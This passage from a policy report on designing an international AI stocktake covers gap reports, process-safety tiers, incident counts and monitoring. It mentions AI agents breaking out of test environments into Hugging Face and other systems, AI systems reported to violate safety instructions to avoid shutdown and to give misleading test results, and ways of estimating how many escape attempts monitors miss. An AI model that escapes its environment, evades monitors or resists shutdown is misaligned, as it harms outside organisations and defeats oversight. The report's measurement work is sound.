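| A fixed set of indicators | No. The writers choose the evidence afresh for each edition | No. The preliminary report has repeatable figures, but the panel has not promised to repeat them |
| A revision policy | Partly. There are new editions, Key Updates and notes on what has changed | Partly. The mandate requires an annual report and allows briefs in between |
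| National inputs | Partly. Nominees comment on drafts, but countries do not submit reports | Partly. The panel consults governments, which have no duty to supply data |
| Pledges to compare with | No national pledges. The writers count companies' safety frameworks | No national pledges |
| A body that must respond | No | Partly. The Dialogue must hear the findings, but nobody has to act on them |

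The first requirement is the easiest to meet. Bengio's team has full discretion over content, so it could add a two-page appendix to the next edition with perhaps ten figures, each with its definition, its source and last year's value. The UN panel could do the same.

Both bodies update their findings, but correcting a series of past figures takes more care. Suppose researchers replace the tasks they use to measure time horizons, and last year's best model scores 25 minutes on the new set instead of 30. If the writers print this year's result next to the old 30, they will understate progress. They would need to restate last year's figure, mark it as revised and keep the original visible. The Safety Report's published review process covers drafts but has no such rule for old figures, and resolution 79/325 has none for the panel.

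National inputs and a duty to respond depend on governments. The climate stocktake had both, since countries reported their emissions and under the Paris Agreement the outcome "shall inform" their next pledges. Resolution 79/325 has no equivalent of either. A government can attend the panel's presentation in Geneva or New York without having to explain whether it agrees.

On the day the September brief came out, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted their call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The power to convene states would tie a measurement directly to a political meeting, which is one form a response to the panel's findings could take. But the declaration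 is from a small minority of UN members, and the findings are very unlikely to have prompted it because the brief appeared on the same day.

### Whether governments should approve the findings

The General Assembly gave its member states no say over the panel's text. A UN office runs the secretariat but does not direct the scientific work, and the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The main argument for this arrangement is that it lets experts work quickly and write bluntly. The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach within about two months, and concluded that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling". The governments that host the leading AI companies would probably not have agreed to that word, or to any text by September. The climate stocktake supports the same argument, since governments softened its experts' wording on fossil fuels.

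Experts still have to compromise when governments are kept out. The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus" among the panel's members, none of whom has to endorse every point. When the brief came out, several members criticised apocalyptic language about AI risk. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the latter. A stocktake should report that disagreement, for instance as a range of estimates, because a single agreed sentence would hide it.

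The case for involving governments is that they can easily ignore findings they had no part in. Governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to disown the conclusions. Tony Oweke also argues that assessments need political legitimacy. Governments hold some of the evidence too, including their own institutes' test results, and they will probably share more of it if they helped design the process.

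Government approval may produce less commitment than its supporters hope, though. Every government accepted the 2023 wording on fossil fuels, but COP31 ended in November 2026 without reaffirming it. An AI review might likewise accept slower and vaguer findings to win governments' approval and still gain little commitment from them.

The current design of the UN panel is a sensible compromise in which governments approve the people and the broad subject, and the experts write the text. For a stocktake, governments should also approve the list of indicators before anyone knows the results, as they did with the climate stocktake's subjects and sources in 2018. Governments would find the results harder to dismiss if they had helped choose the indicators, and the experts could still publish each figure without permission. The review of the Global Digital Compact, during the General Assembly session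 that opens in September 2027, is the obvious occasion to add such a list to the panel's mandate, along with a request that countries supply the data.

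## Reporting a gap when there is no target

Even if governments agreed on a list of AI indicators, someone would still have to decide what to compare each figure with. Climate researchers often use a gap report, which compares what countries have pledged or done with what experts judge to be needed. The best known is the UN Environment Programme's Emissions Gap Report, now in its seventeenth edition. An AI review would have no equivalent of the temperature goal, so it couldn't copy the report's whole method, but it could borrow parts and find substitutes for the rest.

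### How UNEP calculates the emissions gap

Like the stocktake's experts, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) takes the emissions that national pledges imply for a given year and subtracts those in a scenario that respects a temperature limit. The newest edition of its Emissions Gap Report came out on 21 October 2026. Lebanon24's *العالم أمام 4 سنوات حاسمة.. تحذير أممي من كارثة مناخية* ("World faces four decisive years") cites Johan Rockström, director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, as saying that under current pledges the world would emit about 50 billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent in 2035, when it should emit less than 35 billion. UNEP puts the gap at 16 billion tonnes, according to the executive summary reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). This figure assumes that countries also deliver the pledges that depend on conditions such as outside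 funding. The gap is 6 billion tonnes if measured against a scenario that keeps warming below 2 °C.

UNEP calculated the gap of 16 billion tonnes against a new scenario. Last year's edition used a pathway that barely exceeded 1.5 °C and assumed that countries had started cutting emissions in 2020. They hadn't, so UNEP switched to the lowest overshoot still available, in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C and returns to 1.5 °C by 2100. Against the old pathway, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. A reader who took the difference between the two figures as a change over time would wrongly conclude that countries had closed more than a third of the gap.

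Although governments had chosen the temperature goal, the experts still had to make some judgements of their own, including what odds of meeting it to accept. The new scenario has a 66 per cent chance of keeping the peak within that range and about a 50 per cent chance of getting back to 1.5 °C. If UNEP had required better odds, the scenario would have needed deeper cuts and the gap would have been larger.

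The 16 billion tonnes is a gap in ambition, because it would remain even if every country met its pledges. Those pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, while the new scenario requires a 45 per cent cut.

The implementation gap, between pledges and current policies, is only 0.1 or 0.2 °C when measured in projected warming. The world is heading for 2.8 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6 °C if countries fully implement their pledges, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, puts the two figures at 2.7 and 2.6 °C in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). UNEP expects only six members of the G20 group of large economies to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies, so the small gap does not mean that governments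 are close to keeping their promises. It is small largely because the pledges would not lower warming by much.

The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement affected the two gaps in opposite ways. UNEP replaced the American pledge in its calculations with a projection of current US policies. This made the US pledge and policy figures identical, so the country no longer had an implementation gap. This is the main reason the world's implementation gap narrowed, and there was little progress otherwise. But the withdrawal also worsened the outlook under the pledges, as did upward revisions of past emissions, according to report co-author Anne Olhoff in Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

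### The half of the subtraction that AI lacks

AI has no equivalent of the quantity that UNEP subtracts, because there is no agreed limit on risk to derive it from. Climate scientists have models that convert a temperature limit into tonnes of emissions. Even if governments agreed that the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack killing thousands of people must stay below one in a million, they would still need a way to work out from that limit how capable models may become or how strong their safeguards must be.

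AI researchers have no accepted equivalent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and reported no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. Nuclear engineers estimate risk by listing the ways a plant can fail and working out how likely each one is. This works poorly for general-purpose AI because nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments all recommend that developers assess the risks of their most advanced models, but largely leave the method undefined.

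Without national AI pledges, the other half of the subtraction is incomplete too, though companies' promises can partly fill that hole.

### Four substitutes for a target

A review could use four other reference points in place of the missing limit: what was promised, the best current practice, the speed of the hazard and what experts judge is needed. These are suggestions, and governments have not agreed to use any of them for AI. The numbers in the AI examples are invented.

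The delivery gap is the difference between what a developer or government promised and what it did. It is the AI version of the implementation gap. If ten developers promise to test every new model for biological risks before release and seven do, the delivery gap is three developers. Whoever makes the promise sets the standard, so reviewers only have to judge whether each developer kept its promise, though this is hard when the promise was to do "appropriate" testing.

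This gap rewards weak pledges. India's 2030 target limits emissions relative to the size of its economy, so UNEP expects India to meet it under current policies even though its emissions will rise. A developer could likewise score perfectly by promising very little, or close its gap by withdrawing a promise it was unlikely to keep. Reviewers could prevent the latter by continuing to count withdrawn promises and marking them as withdrawn. Climate Action Tracker partly addresses weak pledges by replacing a country's target with its projected emissions when the target allows more emissions than the projection. An AI review could similarly give no credit for a promise to do what the developer did last year.

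The practice gap measures how far developers fall short of the best of their peers. If the most careful developer gives outside testers four weeks with a new model before release and each of the others gives them one week, the practice gap is three weeks. To measure this gap, reviewers have to decide which practice is best. Longer access is not always better, because testers may learn more in one week with a model's safeguards switched off than in four weeks with them on. Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already face a similar problem, because the code calls for "state of the art" methods of risk assessment without defining them.

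A practice gap vanishes if every developer is equally careless. If the careful developer cut its testing from four weeks to one, the gap would fall to zero even though testing had only got worse. If it tested for eight weeks instead, the gap would widen to seven, which would look like bad news. Reviewers could instead compare every developer with the best that any developer has done in any year, and lower that standard only when they publish a reason. That would catch a decline, but it wouldn't help if no developer had ever been careful.

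The speed gap is the difference between how fast the hazard grows and how fast protections improve. It suits AI because some capabilities double within months, so a safeguard that was adequate last year may not be adequate now. But capabilities and protections have no common unit, so the reviewers must choose a measure for each, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose the capability measure doubles in a year, while developers improve a safeguard so that it blocks 99 per cent of attacks instead of 90. The reviewers could correctly report that protections fell behind, because the share of attacks blocked rose by only a tenth, or that they moved well ahead, because the share getting through fell tenfold, from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

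A speed gap can also be zero when protections are terrible, as long as they improve as fast as capabilities. The question behind it is probably the most important of the four, but the number is the least suitable to publish on its own.

The need gap is the difference between what exists and what experts judge necessary. Health planners, for example, can use the age and illnesses of a district's population to estimate how many nurses it needs, then subtract the number it has. Climate bodies assess technology and adaptation needs in a similar way. C2ES counts completed technology needs assessments in 98 developing countries, with 17 more under way. The UN climate secretariat has synthesized such assessments, including countries' action plans and estimated budgets.

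For AI, experts could estimate how many staff and how much compute a safety institute needs to test each new frontier model before release, because the task is well defined. If a government asked them how safe the world needs to be, they would need the missing risk models to answer.

The experts make the value judgement here, and so does whoever appoints them, though less visibly. How many staff an institute needs depends on how thorough its tests should be, which depends on how much risk the experts will tolerate. Many of the people who know this work best are employed by the institutes, which would benefit from a high estimate, or by developers, which might prefer a low one. Even without such interests, it is difficult to get well-calibrated numbers from experts, as Jackson and colleagues note. The stocktake should therefore report the need as a range, with the assumptions behind each end.

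### A worked example: who has outside testing

Reviewers using simple counts can reach opposite conclusions depending on what they count. In this invented example, five developers account for all use of frontier models, and three of them have outside testing in the first year.

| Developer | Share of frontier use | Outside testing, year 1 | Outside testing, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | Yes | No |
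| B | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 15% | No | Yes |
| D | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| E | 5% | No | Yes |
| Gap, unweighted | | 40% | 20% |
| Gap, weighted by use | | 20% | 45% |

The coverage gap is the share of developers, or of their use, that lacks outside testing. The unweighted gap counts each developer equally, so two untested developers out of five make a gap of 40 per cent in year 1. The weighted gap counts each developer in proportion to its use, so C and E make a gap of 15 + 5 = 20 per cent. The weighted gap is 1 − Σsᵢtᵢ, where sᵢ is a developer's share of use and tᵢ is 1 if it has outside testing and 0 if it doesn't. Setting every share to one fifth gives the unweighted gap.

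In year 2, C and E start outside testing, but A, the largest developer, stops. The unweighted gap halves to 20 per cent, because only one developer in five is now untested. The weighted gap more than doubles, to 45 per cent. Both figures are correct, so a minister who wanted good news could cite the first and an opponent the second.

The better version depends on the hazard. Harm from bad medical advice grows roughly with the number of people who use a model, so weighting by use makes sense. But thieves can steal a model that has hardly any users, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were being evaluated at OpenAI, not serving the public. For hazards like these, E matters about as much as A, so the unweighted gap is the better guide. Even the unweighted gap may understate the risk, since one careless developer could be enough to cause the harm.

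The weighted gap can also change when no developer changes its testing. Suppose that after year 1, A loses 15 percentage points of use to C and everything else stays the same. C has no outside testing, so the weighted gap rises from 20 to 35 per cent. The increase matters because more people now rely on an untested developer, but it doesn't mean any developer has become more careless. Reviewers can separate the two effects by recalculating last year's gap with this year's shares. Here that also gives 35 per cent, so the whole increase comes from the shift in use.

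An AI review should publish both versions and the table behind them. It should also report when a change comes from its own methods. In *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), for example, UNEP attributed 0.1 °C of the previous year's improvement to updated methods.

### Whether every gap contains a target

A sceptical government could object that all these gaps assume a target. A coverage gap of 20 per cent is a shortfall only if coverage should be 100 per cent, and nobody has agreed that it should. The emissions gap assumes a target too. IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large* (2025) gives the standard description of it, as the gap between actual emissions and "where they ought to be" to meet the Paris goals. But governments accepted those goals when they joined the Paris Agreement, whereas the experts behind an AI gap report would be choosing the target themselves.

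The objection is mostly right. It applies fully to the need gap, because an expert estimate of what is necessary is effectively a target, and the parties never agreed to it. The practice gap assumes that everyone should copy the best developer, and the speed gap assumes that protections should keep up. The delivery gap is the least vulnerable because it assumes only that people should keep their promises, and those who made the promises chose the level themselves.

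Reviewers can meet much of the objection by publishing the indicator itself next to several reference points, without calling any of the differences a gap. The UN's climate secretariat did something like this on 27 October 2026. It calculated that current pledges would cut emissions by 6 per cent between 2019 and 2035, compared with the 60 per cent needed for 1.5 °C and the 37 per cent needed for 2 °C, according to The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). A government that takes only the 2 °C limit seriously can still use the 6 per cent. (UNEP's range of 11 to 15 per cent, published six days earlier, starts from 2025, so the base year has to be printed too.)

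For year 2 of the invented example, suppose that A, B and D had promised outside testing. The entry might read: "Outside testing covered 55 per cent of frontier use, down from 80 per cent last year. Developers with 80 per cent of use had promised it, and those that kept the promise account for 35 per cent of use." A reader could accept all of these figures and still think outside testing is a waste of money.

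This doesn't fully answer the objection. Somebody put outside testing on the list of indicators because they believed it mattered, and no choice of reference points removes that judgement. Using several reference points also makes it easier for governments to quote the flattering one, or to argue for leaving out last year's figure when it would show a decline. Fixing the reference points in advance, along with the indicators, would limit this. The entry would show that coverage had fallen and that developer A had broken its promise, but governments couldn't use it to decide whether 55 per cent was enough.

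## Leading and lagging indicators, and what incident counts show

A leading indicator measures conditions that come before harm, such as dangerous capabilities or missing safeguards. Whether a developer lets outsiders test its models is a leading indicator, because reviewers can find this out before anyone gets hurt. A lagging indicator, such as a count of incidents, measures harm that has already occurred. Governments will want an AI review to include an incident count, because they are trying to prevent harm and because a death is harder to dispute than a test score. But even an accurate count can be a very poor guide to danger if it counts the wrong events, as the oil industry learned from an explosion.

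### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped in flammable liquid without draining any. By 1.04 p.m. the liquid was 48 metres deep, but the control system showed 2.4 metres, and a separate high-level alarm never went off. The liquid overflowed, passed through relief valves into an old vent stack and shot out into the open air, where the vapour exploded at 1.20 p.m. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), puts the toll at 15 dead and 180 injured.

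The refinery had a very low injury rate at the time. BP had mainly used injury rates to judge process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases). After the accident, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) concluded that improving injury rates had given the company a "false sense of confidence".

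Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which tend to hurt one worker at a time, while explosions come from corroded pipes, faulty alarms and excess pressure. A company can therefore lower its injury rate with handrails and better boots while its equipment decays. The official American injury rate also excludes deaths, so it left out the 23 people who had died at the refinery in the previous 30 years.

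The federal workplace safety regulator also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. According to the CSB, this left less attention for rare catastrophes. An AI review would make a similar mistake if it judged the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack by the number of complaints about chatbots' wrong answers.

### The four tiers of API RP 754

The CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to write a standard for better indicators. API published the first edition in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754 (RP 754). It sorts indicators into four tiers, from serious accidents down to the everyday habits that prevent them. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, explains the tiers in its companion *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators*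 (2022). The AI column below is a suggested equivalent that no standards body has adopted.

| Tier | In a refinery | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release with serious consequences, such as a death or a fire that costs the company $100,000 or more | An AI system causes deaths or major damage |
| 2 | A release with lesser consequences, such as a fire that costs between $2,500 and $100,000 | An agent gets into an outside system and does limited damage |
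| 3 | A challenge to a safety system, or another near miss | A monitor stops an agent that is trying to leave its test environment |
| 4 | The state of management and working habits, as audits and field observations find it | The share of new models that went through every promised test before release |

Tier 1 is the most lagging and Tier 4 the most leading, but an event can be both a lagging and a leading indicator. A Tier 2 event is a lagging indicator of the damage it did and, according to CCPS, a leading indicator of Tier 1 events, because it exposes a weakness that could cause a worse event.

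For the top two tiers, companies divide the number of events by the hours their staff and contractors worked, then multiply by 200,000, which is roughly a year's work for 100 people. A refinery with two Tier 1 events in 4 million hours would have a rate of 0.1. Because everyone uses the same definitions and denominator, API's *Recommended Practice 754* treats these two tiers as suitable for national public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use.

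According to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the CSB objected in 2012 that Tier 1 and 2 events were probably too rare to be useful indicators for single sites, or even for many companies, and that the standard did not address statistical power. Tier 3 and 4 events are much more common, but each site defines them differently, so the counts can't be compared across sites. The committee that wrote the standard had no statisticians, and the union had walked out in 2009 because industry representatives outnumbered everyone else. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, also by the CSB, records that the board accepted the standard in 2022, after the third edition.

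An AI review faces the same trade-off and has fewer Tier 1 events to count. Its designers should therefore spend most of their effort on common definitions for Tier 3 and 4 indicators, which the oil industry left each site to define for itself.

### Why a count of catastrophes cannot steer

Suppose that no AI catastrophe has happened in n years. How high could the yearly rate still be?

If catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per year, the probability of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). The usual 95 per cent upper bound on λ is the rate at which n years without a catastrophe would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

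After five years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the annual rate is 3/5, or 0.6, so the record is compatible with more than one catastrophe every two years. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to support the claim that the rate is below 1 per cent a year.

A single event isn't enough to estimate the rate of catastrophes precisely. With one catastrophe in five years, the obvious estimate is 0.2 a year, but the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.95, or from one a century to almost one a year.

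Such a count would give a government hardly any feedback on its policies. If new rules halved the true rate of catastrophe from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent, the chance of a decade without one would rise from 82 per cent to 90 per cent. The count would most likely be zero either way, so the government couldn't tell whether its rules had worked.

These figures are optimistic because they assume a constant rate. If the rate doubled every year as models became more capable, five years without a catastrophe would put the upper bound for the latest year at about 1.55 catastrophes. Even an infinitely long record without one would lower that bound only to 1.5, because the early years would have been so much safer that they provide little evidence about the present. The Baker Panel also warned that time without an accident does not necessarily mean all is well and can breed complacency.

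Some industries get around this problem by pooling data. A hundred similar reactors produce 300 reactor-years of experience in three calendar years. Pooling also works for minor AI failures. If agents try 3,000 realistic tasks in a test and never leave their permitted environment, the upper bound on the escape rate is 3/3,000, or one per thousand tasks. For a company that runs a million tasks a year, that bound allows 1,000 escapes. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, but every copy of a model has the same flaws. Pooling is not possible for a catastrophe that affects the whole world, because there is only one world to observe.

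### When near misses predict disasters

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so reviewers can see trends in them within a year or two. Safety experts have argued for most of a century about whether those trends help predict disasters.

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. People usually draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers took it to mean that preventing accidents at the bottom would reduce those at the top in proportion.

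Critics reply that the ratio differs greatly from one kind of accident to another, and that they cannot check Heinrich's figure because his records are not available. They also argue that reducing minor injuries such as cut fingers does not make an explosion less likely.

Each side is right about some accidents. When two workers fall from the same ladder, one may get a bruise and the other a broken neck, mostly by luck. For falls like these, minor accidents predict serious ones, and fixing the ladder prevents both. Heinrich was writing about groups of similar accidents, but many of his followers dropped that condition.

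Texas City fits this reading well. The injury rate did not help predict the explosion because tripping over a hose and overfilling a tower have different causes. But in the years before the explosion, flammable material had escaped from the same vent stack in eight serious releases, and most startups of the unit had produced high liquid levels in the same tower. According to the CSB, neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated these events. They were the right near misses to count because each involved some of the same steps that later led to the disaster.

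An AI agent that escapes its test environment without causing harm is plausibly a near miss for an escape that does cause harm, but a chatbot that gives bad legal advice is not. Misuse is a less clear case. If a developer's filter stops clumsy requests for help with a cyberattack, the number of successful small misuses will fall, but skilled attackers may get past the filter as easily as before, in which case the bottom of the triangle would shrink without any change at the top.

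Near misses are also a less reliable indicator for AI than for refineries, because an AI system may behave differently when it is inspected, whereas a corroded valve does not. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports laboratory cases in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and says that leading systems are getting better at producing misleading results in tests. If models become better at avoiding detection, monitors will catch fewer near misses as the danger grows.

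A rising count is also ambiguous, because it can mean that more has gone wrong or that staff have started to report what they used to ignore. The Baker Panel thought BP's system probably led to under-reporting of near misses, which left the company with an incomplete picture of its refineries. The CSB later criticised RP 754 for not doing enough to protect employees who report near misses. If an AI company ties bonuses to a low number of near misses, the reported number will probably be low regardless of how its agents behave.

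### Testing an indicator for a disaster nobody has seen

The normal way to validate a leading indicator is to check whether it moves before the outcome does. Chemical companies can do this within the tiers. CCPS's industry workshop *Process Safety Metrics* teaches participants to test each Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicator for its "leading value". If overdue inspections rise at some plants and small releases then rise at the same plants, overdue inspections are probably worth keeping as an indicator.

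Reviewers can't run this check against an AI catastrophe that has never occurred, but they can break the path to one into steps and check the early steps. Nuclear engineers took a similar approach in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to Jackson and colleagues.

In an invented AI version, agents make 1,000 attempts in one year to leave their test environments. Monitors miss one attempt in ten, and one in 20 of the missed attempts leads to a break-in at another organisation, which makes 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5 break-ins. If one break-in in 500 led to a catastrophe, the expected rate would be 0.01 catastrophes a year.

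Researchers could measure everything in this chain except the last step. If attempts doubled while the monitors stayed the same, break-ins should roughly double. If that didn't happen over several years, attempts would be a poor indicator and reviewers should drop the indicator. This test can validate attempts as a predictor of break-ins, but the step from a break-in to a catastrophe would remain a judgement, and the review should label it as one.

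The multiplication also assumes that safeguards fail independently. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, independence means that all three fail together only one time in a thousand. If one cause can disable them all, they could fail together as often as one time in ten. At Texas City, staff had reported faults in the tower's level indicator, its sight glass and a pressure valve before the startup began. Jackson and colleagues discuss a better tool, the Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. Researchers can update it with benchmark results, simulated attacks and real incidents, but they still need estimates for steps that nobody has observed.

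Testers could collect some of the missing data by planting failures. With a developer's agreement, and without telling the people who watch the monitors, they could instruct a harmless agent to try to leave its environment. If the monitors caught 60 per cent of planted attempts and 30 real ones, the total number of real attempts would be about 30/0.6 = 50. Real attempts may be harder to spot than planted ones, so 50 is probably too low, but it is a better estimate than 30. Repeating the exercise each year would show whether a change in the count came from the agents' behaviour or the monitors' detection rate.

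### How the incident databases collect and classify events

Public counts of AI incidents come mostly from the news. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan news articles, pick out those about harm from AI, and group articles about the same event. It classes an event as an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and as a hazard if the event could plausibly lead to harm, so most near misses would be hazards.

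The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. They accept alleged harms and near harms, so an entry does not mean anyone has proved what happened.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. This makes the entries more useful, but the tracker still lacks any incident the database misses, and a rise in both counts as only one piece of evidence. The tracker takes its risk categories from MIT's AI Risk Repository, and Jackson and colleagues note that many of the repository's entries overlap. A deepfake used for fraud could reasonably be classified as misinformation or as crime, so a change in how the model classifies such cases could look like a trend.

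Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on the AI Incident Database, reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD monitor has been recording a few hundred a month. The two use different rules and different ways of finding events, so the gap between their counts doesn't measure how dangerous AI is. Even the 55 per cent rise in the AI Index figures could have several causes.

One is media coverage. Suppose 200 incidents happen each year, and journalists report 20 per cent of them in the first year and 35 per cent in the second. The database would grow by 40 incidents and then by 70, a rise of 75 per cent, even though the number of actual incidents stayed the same. Coverage is also uneven. An incident in English at a famous company is much more likely to enter the database than one in Amharic at a small bank. Once many newspapers have run a story about chatbots inventing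 court cases, editors may also lose interest in the next one.

Definitions also change. When the chemical industry revised its metrics in 2021, it moved outdoor spills of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and stopped counting spills of moderate ones in either tier. CCPS acknowledges that this may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount that companies spill. Someone who compared 2020 with 2022 without knowing about the revision could easily mistake its effect for progress. Editors of AI incident databases will have to restate earlier counts whenever they make a similar revision.

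The databases also don't record how much people use AI, so they can't show the rate of incidents per use. Incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. If use grew by 55 per cent over the same period, the rate stayed about the same, and if use doubled, the rate fell. Published figures on AI use cover different groups of people, so it is hard to say which happened.

Incident counts work worst for common harms. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that AI-generated child sexual abuse material now circulates more frequently online. A news story about thousands of such images might become one database entry, just as a single embarrassing chatbot reply might. Victim surveys and police records would measure fraud and abusive images much better. Incident databases are more useful for unusual events that someone needs to examine one at a time.

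### The 2026 agent incidents as a test of counting

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed cases in which AI agents had reached outside systems without permission. Such cases are difficult to count, even though they should suit an incident count well because they are unusual, potentially serious and traceable to a particular developer.

The best-known case is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It is one incident if you count victims or evaluations, but could be as many as 1,200 if you count agents, depending on what an agent must do to qualify. The choice of unit matters more in a messier case. If a single faulty test setup let agents into four companies' systems on three nights, the developer could honestly report one fault, three episodes or four victims.

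Reviewers should count one incident for each underlying failure, because that is what the developer has to fix. But this rule would let a company bundle a year of break-ins into one "configuration problem", so each entry should also give the number of organisations affected and the date of each occurrence.

Severity is harder to measure. The chemical industry scores each Tier 1 event in five categories: harm to people, fire damage, material released, disruption to the community and harm to the environment. An event gets 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each category that applies, for a total of 1 to 135. The death of one worker earns 9 points and the deaths of several earn 27. This makes severity comparable across companies, but the weights are value judgements. For harm to people, 27 accidents that each cause a minor injury score the same in total as one accident that kills several workers. An accident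 that kills 15 workers also scores the same in that category as one that kills two.

An AI version would need different categories, such as what the agent could read, what it changed, how long it had access and how hard the damage was to undo. It would also need a separate score for what could have happened. The Hugging Face breach was a computer break-in, so it would score low on any scale built around deaths and evacuations. Yet the UN's scientific panel saw in it the three conditions for losing control of an AI system. A single score could not show both the limited harm and the alarming potential. The score for potential harm is much more subjective, so two people should assign it separately and the review should publish any disagreement.

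The third problem is delay. The incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took place on 18 June 2026, but the government received notice only on 10 September, 84 days later. A review that stopped collecting data at the end of August could not have learned of it from the government. The count for the latest period in any incident series is therefore almost always too low, and a careless reader will mistake this for an improvement.

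Epidemiologists have the same problem with late reports of disease, and they use past delays to estimate how many cases are still to be reported. If a review usually finds 75 per cent of the incidents that eventually become known, and it finds 45, the eventual total will be about 45/0.75 = 60. The correction fails when delays change, for instance because a new law sets a deadline for reporting.

The 84 days also combine delay in discovery with delay in reporting, which have different remedies. A developer that notices a break-in after 80 days and reports it within four has poor monitoring but prompt reporting, while one that notices on the first day and waits 83 has working monitoring, but someone there has chosen not to report sooner. An incident record should therefore include at least four dates: when the event began, when the developer discovered it, when those affected received notice,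 and when the public found out.

The four companies that disclosed incidents did not necessarily have the worst ones. A developer that searches its old logs will find more cases than one that doesn't, and a developer with no logs will find none. Other developers may have started looking for similar cases after the first disclosures, in which case some of the incidents disclosed in 2026 were found only because of that search. Ranking companies by number of incidents would make those that searched hardest look worse.

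### What to publish beside the count

A review should publish severity, exposure, reporting delay and source next to every raw count. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in which agents reached outside systems | 40 | 60 |
| Severity: incidents rated serious | 8 | 6 |
| Exposure: agent runs with internet access | 10 million | 30 million |
| Incidents per million runs | 4 | 2 |
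| Reporting delay: median days from event to publication | 90 | 30 |
| Source: incidents first reported by the developer | 10 | 36 |

The raw count of incidents rose by half, but agents ran three times as often, so the rate per million runs halved. Part of the rise in the count is probably an artefact of faster reporting, because more of year 2's incidents had become public when the reviewers counted them. Developers were the first to report 60 per cent of incidents in year 2, up from 25 per cent, which suggests that they were watching their agents more closely or had become more willing to disclose what they saw.

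The review should include both the incident rate and the raw count. The rate better shows whether a typical run has become safer, but the total harm to outsiders depends on how many incidents there are. If use grows quickly enough, that total can rise even if developers make every run safer each year.

Exposure will be the hardest column to fill, because only developers know how many runs their agents make. Other hazards would need other measures of exposure, such as the number of users. Until developers supply these figures, the review should list exposure as "unknown" and avoid describing a rise in the incident count as a rise in risk.

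The source row should at least distinguish developers, victims, governments and journalists, and show how many incidents a second source has confirmed. An incident that only the developer has described may be more serious than it sounds, and one reported in only one news article may not have happened as described.

The review should also publish the list of incidents behind the totals, with names removed where security requires it, because a global total could hide one developer's bad year. BP combined safety data from its refineries at each level of the company. The Baker Panel found that by the time the data formally reached the head of the refining business, it no longer showed the results for individual refineries separately.

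Even with all these columns, small numbers are easy to overinterpret. Serious incidents in the example fell from eight to six. If the true average was seven in both years, chance alone would produce a fall of two or more about a third of the time. The review should print that probability next to the fall, because a minister would be tempted to claim credit for it.

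## Tracking capability trends when models reach the top of the tests

Capability is probably the easiest leading indicator to measure, because researchers can test a model the day it comes out. They mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that every model attempts under the same rules. Once the best models get nearly every task right, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, a problem researchers call benchmark saturation. A review that kept using a saturated benchmark would report that progress had stopped, even if models were still improving.

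### Two tests that lasted months

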